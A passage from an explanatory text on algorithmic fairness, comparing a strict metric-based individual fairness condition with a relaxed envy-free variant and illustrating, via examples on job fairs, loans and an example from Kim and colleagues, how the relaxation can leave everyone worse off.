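- is no better, in i's own view, than what i actually receives.

Under the new condition, each student at the fair can have their favourite employer. A student with much lower grades is not entitled to the same interview, because a large distance permits very different treatment. The strict condition and envy-freeness each imply the new condition, so it allows every decision that either of them allows and can allow others.

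The new rule changes nothing for loans if everyone prefers a higher chance of approval. It then requires h(x) ≥ h(x′) − d(x, x′) for one person and h(x′) ≥ h(x) − d(x, x′) for the other, which together are the strict condition. *On Fairness and Stability in Two-Sided Matchings* (2021) extends the idea to matching problems, such as assigning doctors, and adds a small tolerance.

The extra freedom can also harm people. In an example from Kim and colleagues, everyone is at distance 0 and values only outcome p. The decision-maker would most like to give half the people q and the other half r. The strict condition requires identical treatment, and the decision-maker's best option is then to give everyone p. The relaxed rule permits the split because nobody envies anyone else, but it leaves everyone worse off. Kim and colleagues suggest preventing this by also requiring that each person do at least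 as well as under a chosen solution that satisfies the strict condition.
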